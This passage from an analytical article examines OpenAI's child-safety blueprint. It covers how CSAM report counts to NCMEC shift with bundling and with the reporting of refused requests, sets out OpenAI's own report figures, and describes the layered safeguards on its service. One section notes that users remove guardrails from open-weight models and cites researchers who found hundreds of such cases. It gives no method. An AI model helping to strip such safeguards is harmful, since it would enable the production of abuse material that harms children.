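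Better reports from OpenAI alone would barely change the national figures. Eight companies filed 17 million reports in 2025, or 81% of the total, according to The Washington Times (2026). The day after OpenAI published its blueprint, the newspaper reported that Senator Grassley had written to companies about reports that lacked the data police need. Any improvement in quality depends mostly on the companies that file the most reports, and the blueprint is not binding on them.

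### How the count could fall or rise with no change in abuse

OpenAI advises providers to bundle reports by user. A provider that does this would send NCMEC one report, instead of 100, for an account containing 100 illegal images.

The fall would be smaller for a whole company. If 50 of its users have 100 illegal images each and 5,000 others have one each, separate reporting produces 10,000 reports and bundling produces 5,050. The bundled figure is more informative because it equals the number of accounts involved, but it still isn't the number of offenders, since OpenAI says some people it bans open new accounts.

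Bundling is therefore worth doing, but it makes report counts from before and after the change hard to compare. Analysts could start a new series if all companies switched on the same day, but companies would switch at different times, and the national total could drift downwards for years. Something similar may have happened in 2024, when the number of CyberTipline reports fell, partly because of bundling. Coffren testified that reports of children at risk of imminent harm kept arriving in large numbers that year. The number of files is a safer guide across such a change, because bundling doesn't alter it.

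Reporting blocked attempts can raise the number of reports even when a service produces fewer illegal images. Suppose users ask an AI service for such images 1,000 times a year. In the first year, the service refuses 700 requests and produces 300 images, and the company reports only the images. The next year, it improves its safeguards, refuses all 1,000 requests and reports every one. Reports rise from 300 to 1,000, although the service produced no images that year.

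| Change | Reports before | Reports after | What happened to the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundling one user's files | 100 | 1 | The same 100 images |
| Bundling across a whole company | 10,000 | 5,050 | The same 10,000 images |
| Refusing every request and reporting the attempts | 300 | 1,000 | A fall from 300 new images to none |

In the last row, reports more than triple because the company has stopped the images, so a headline about a "surge in AI abuse reports" would wrongly suggest that the problem was getting worse. Repeated attempts also complicate the count, because one person who rewords a request 40 times could account for either 40 reports or one.

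Reports of attempts can still give the police a reason to investigate, because someone who asks for such images may be abusing a child or may already have a collection. But totals that mix attempts with finished images can't show how many images people made. NCMEC would need to count the two separately, and companies would need to specify which they are reporting.

### OpenAI's own reports

OpenAI's figures show how hard it is to interpret a rise in reports. It sent 75,027 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, about 79 times as many as a year earlier. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, it sent 126,597 in the first half of 2026, a further increase of 69%.

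| Period | Reports | Pieces of content | Content per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Growth in use explains only a small part of the first jump. According to Briefly, ChatGPT had four times as many weekly users in August 2025 as a year before. If reports had grown only as fast as the number of users, they would have risen to about 3,800. Instead, reports per user rose roughly 20-fold.

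Either misuse became much more common among users or OpenAI began catching and reporting much more of it. Better detection and reporting could explain the whole difference if the company had gone from reporting 4% of cases to reporting 80%. More likely, several things changed at once. Each new feature like ChatGPT's image and file uploads gives users another way to misuse the service and gives OpenAI more material to scan.

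OpenAI's total also depends on what the company chooses to report. By September 2025 it was reporting requests as well as uploads, so its total includes attempts that produced nothing. Because the half-year totals don't separate uploads, refused requests and generated images, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 126,597 reports involve a new AI-generated image.

The totals also count some cases more than once. OpenAI says that it may file several reports about one user or piece of content, and that it counts the supplementary reports it sends when it learns more about a serious case. A company that investigates more thoroughly will therefore appear to have more abuse on its service.

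NCMEC's 2025 breakdown suggests that many of OpenAI's reports were hard to classify. Excluding Amazon's reports, about 52,000 fell into the categories for generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM, attempting to generate it, training data and chats. OpenAI alone filed 75,027 reports in six months. If NCMEC counted all of those as AI-related, at least 23,000 must have been in the two vaguest categories (users who altered or engaged with existing files, and reports where AI's role was unclear) or in the part of the total that NCMEC did not break down.

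The 69% growth from 2025 to 2026 more plausibly reflects an increase in misuse, because OpenAI already had its detection and reporting in place. But it doesn't measure the size of any increase, since the company may have gained users or improved its classifiers over the year, and either would raise the count.

### Where a company's safeguards end

The blueprint's third priority is to stop abuse inside the AI system. OpenAI recommends several layers of controls because no single one is enough. The model refuses illegal requests. Other software checks uploads against lists of known CSAM, estimates whether new images are likely to be illegal, and looks for users who keep trying. Trained staff review what the software flags, and the company can then block the account and report it.

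OpenAI already does most of this and also removes CSAM from its training data. It applies the same rules to developers who build apps with its models, warning them when their users break the rules and banning developers who let the problem persist. The company acknowledges that even the most advanced systems "aren't foolproof", but it doesn't publish how often its models refuse abusive requests or fail to do so.

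All of these controls depend on the model running on computers the company can monitor. The developer of an open-weight model can clean the training data and train the model to refuse before release, but it can't monitor how people use the model afterwards, suspend users or take the model back. Users can also remove the model's protections. NAAG cites a Reuters report that researchers at the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed a model's guardrails.

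The Anderegg case shows how this affects the figures. Prosecutors say he made the images with a generator installed on his own laptop. No AI company reported him. NCMEC learned of the case because Meta reported images he had allegedly sent to a child on Instagram. If he had kept the images to himself, the CyberTipline would probably never have received a report.

Strong safeguards on commercial services could increase the amount of material that reports miss. Suppose the 1,000 requests in the earlier example came from 1,000 different people, and a quarter of them give up on the AI service, install an open-weight model at home and make ten images each. The company's reports would fall from 1,000 to 750, while the number of new images would rise from zero to 2,500. The number of people who switch is unknown. Many may lack the patience or skill, and for them a refusal prevents harm. Keeping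 abuse off the most popular services is worthwhile even if some offenders go elsewhere, but a fall in those services' reports wouldn't prove that the safeguards had worked.

The blueprint doesn't discuss open-weight models. The state laws it recommends would still apply to people who use those models, since a ban on an image doesn't depend on where someone made it.

### What OpenAI stands to gain

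OpenAI has an interest in most of these proposals. Attempt laws put responsibility on the user who types the request, and the blueprint proposes no equivalent penalty for a company whose system fulfils it. A safe harbour would reduce OpenAI's legal risk. Bundling would cut paperwork for providers as well as for NCMEC, as the blueprint says. OpenAI already follows much of the advice on safeguards, so a standard based on it would cost OpenAI less than competitors that do not.

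The people quoted in support also have ties to OpenAI, so their support is not an independent assessment. OpenAI is an industry co-chair of the Attorney General Alliance's AI task force, which Jackson and Brown also lead. Thorn supplies the classifier that OpenAI uses to look for new abuse images. These ties are a normal result of working on the same problem, and Jackson and Brown did voice a reservation.

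OpenAI had another reason to look responsible when it released the blueprint. In its coverage, eWeek noted that Meta and Google had recently lost court cases over child safety, and that OpenAI faced lawsuits over the alleged psychological effects of its products.

Self-interest doesn't make the proposals wrong. NAAG also favours protection for good-faith testing, and fewer duplicate reports would help investigators as well as companies. Self-interest shows more clearly in the blueprint's lack of penalties for companies, independent checks and an obligation to publish. Those measures are close to what Jackson and Brown meant by accountability.

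OpenAI could supply some of that itself by publishing how many of its reports concern uploads, refused requests and finished images, and how many separate accounts they involve. Its figures already allow a rough check on whether it follows the blueprint's advice that companies stop sending one report per file. In the first half of 2026, it still averaged one piece of content per report. Some reports may have bundled several files, because supplementary reports with no new content can lower the average. The blueprint also came out less than three months before the period ended. If OpenAI follows its own advice, the average should rise in the second half of the year.
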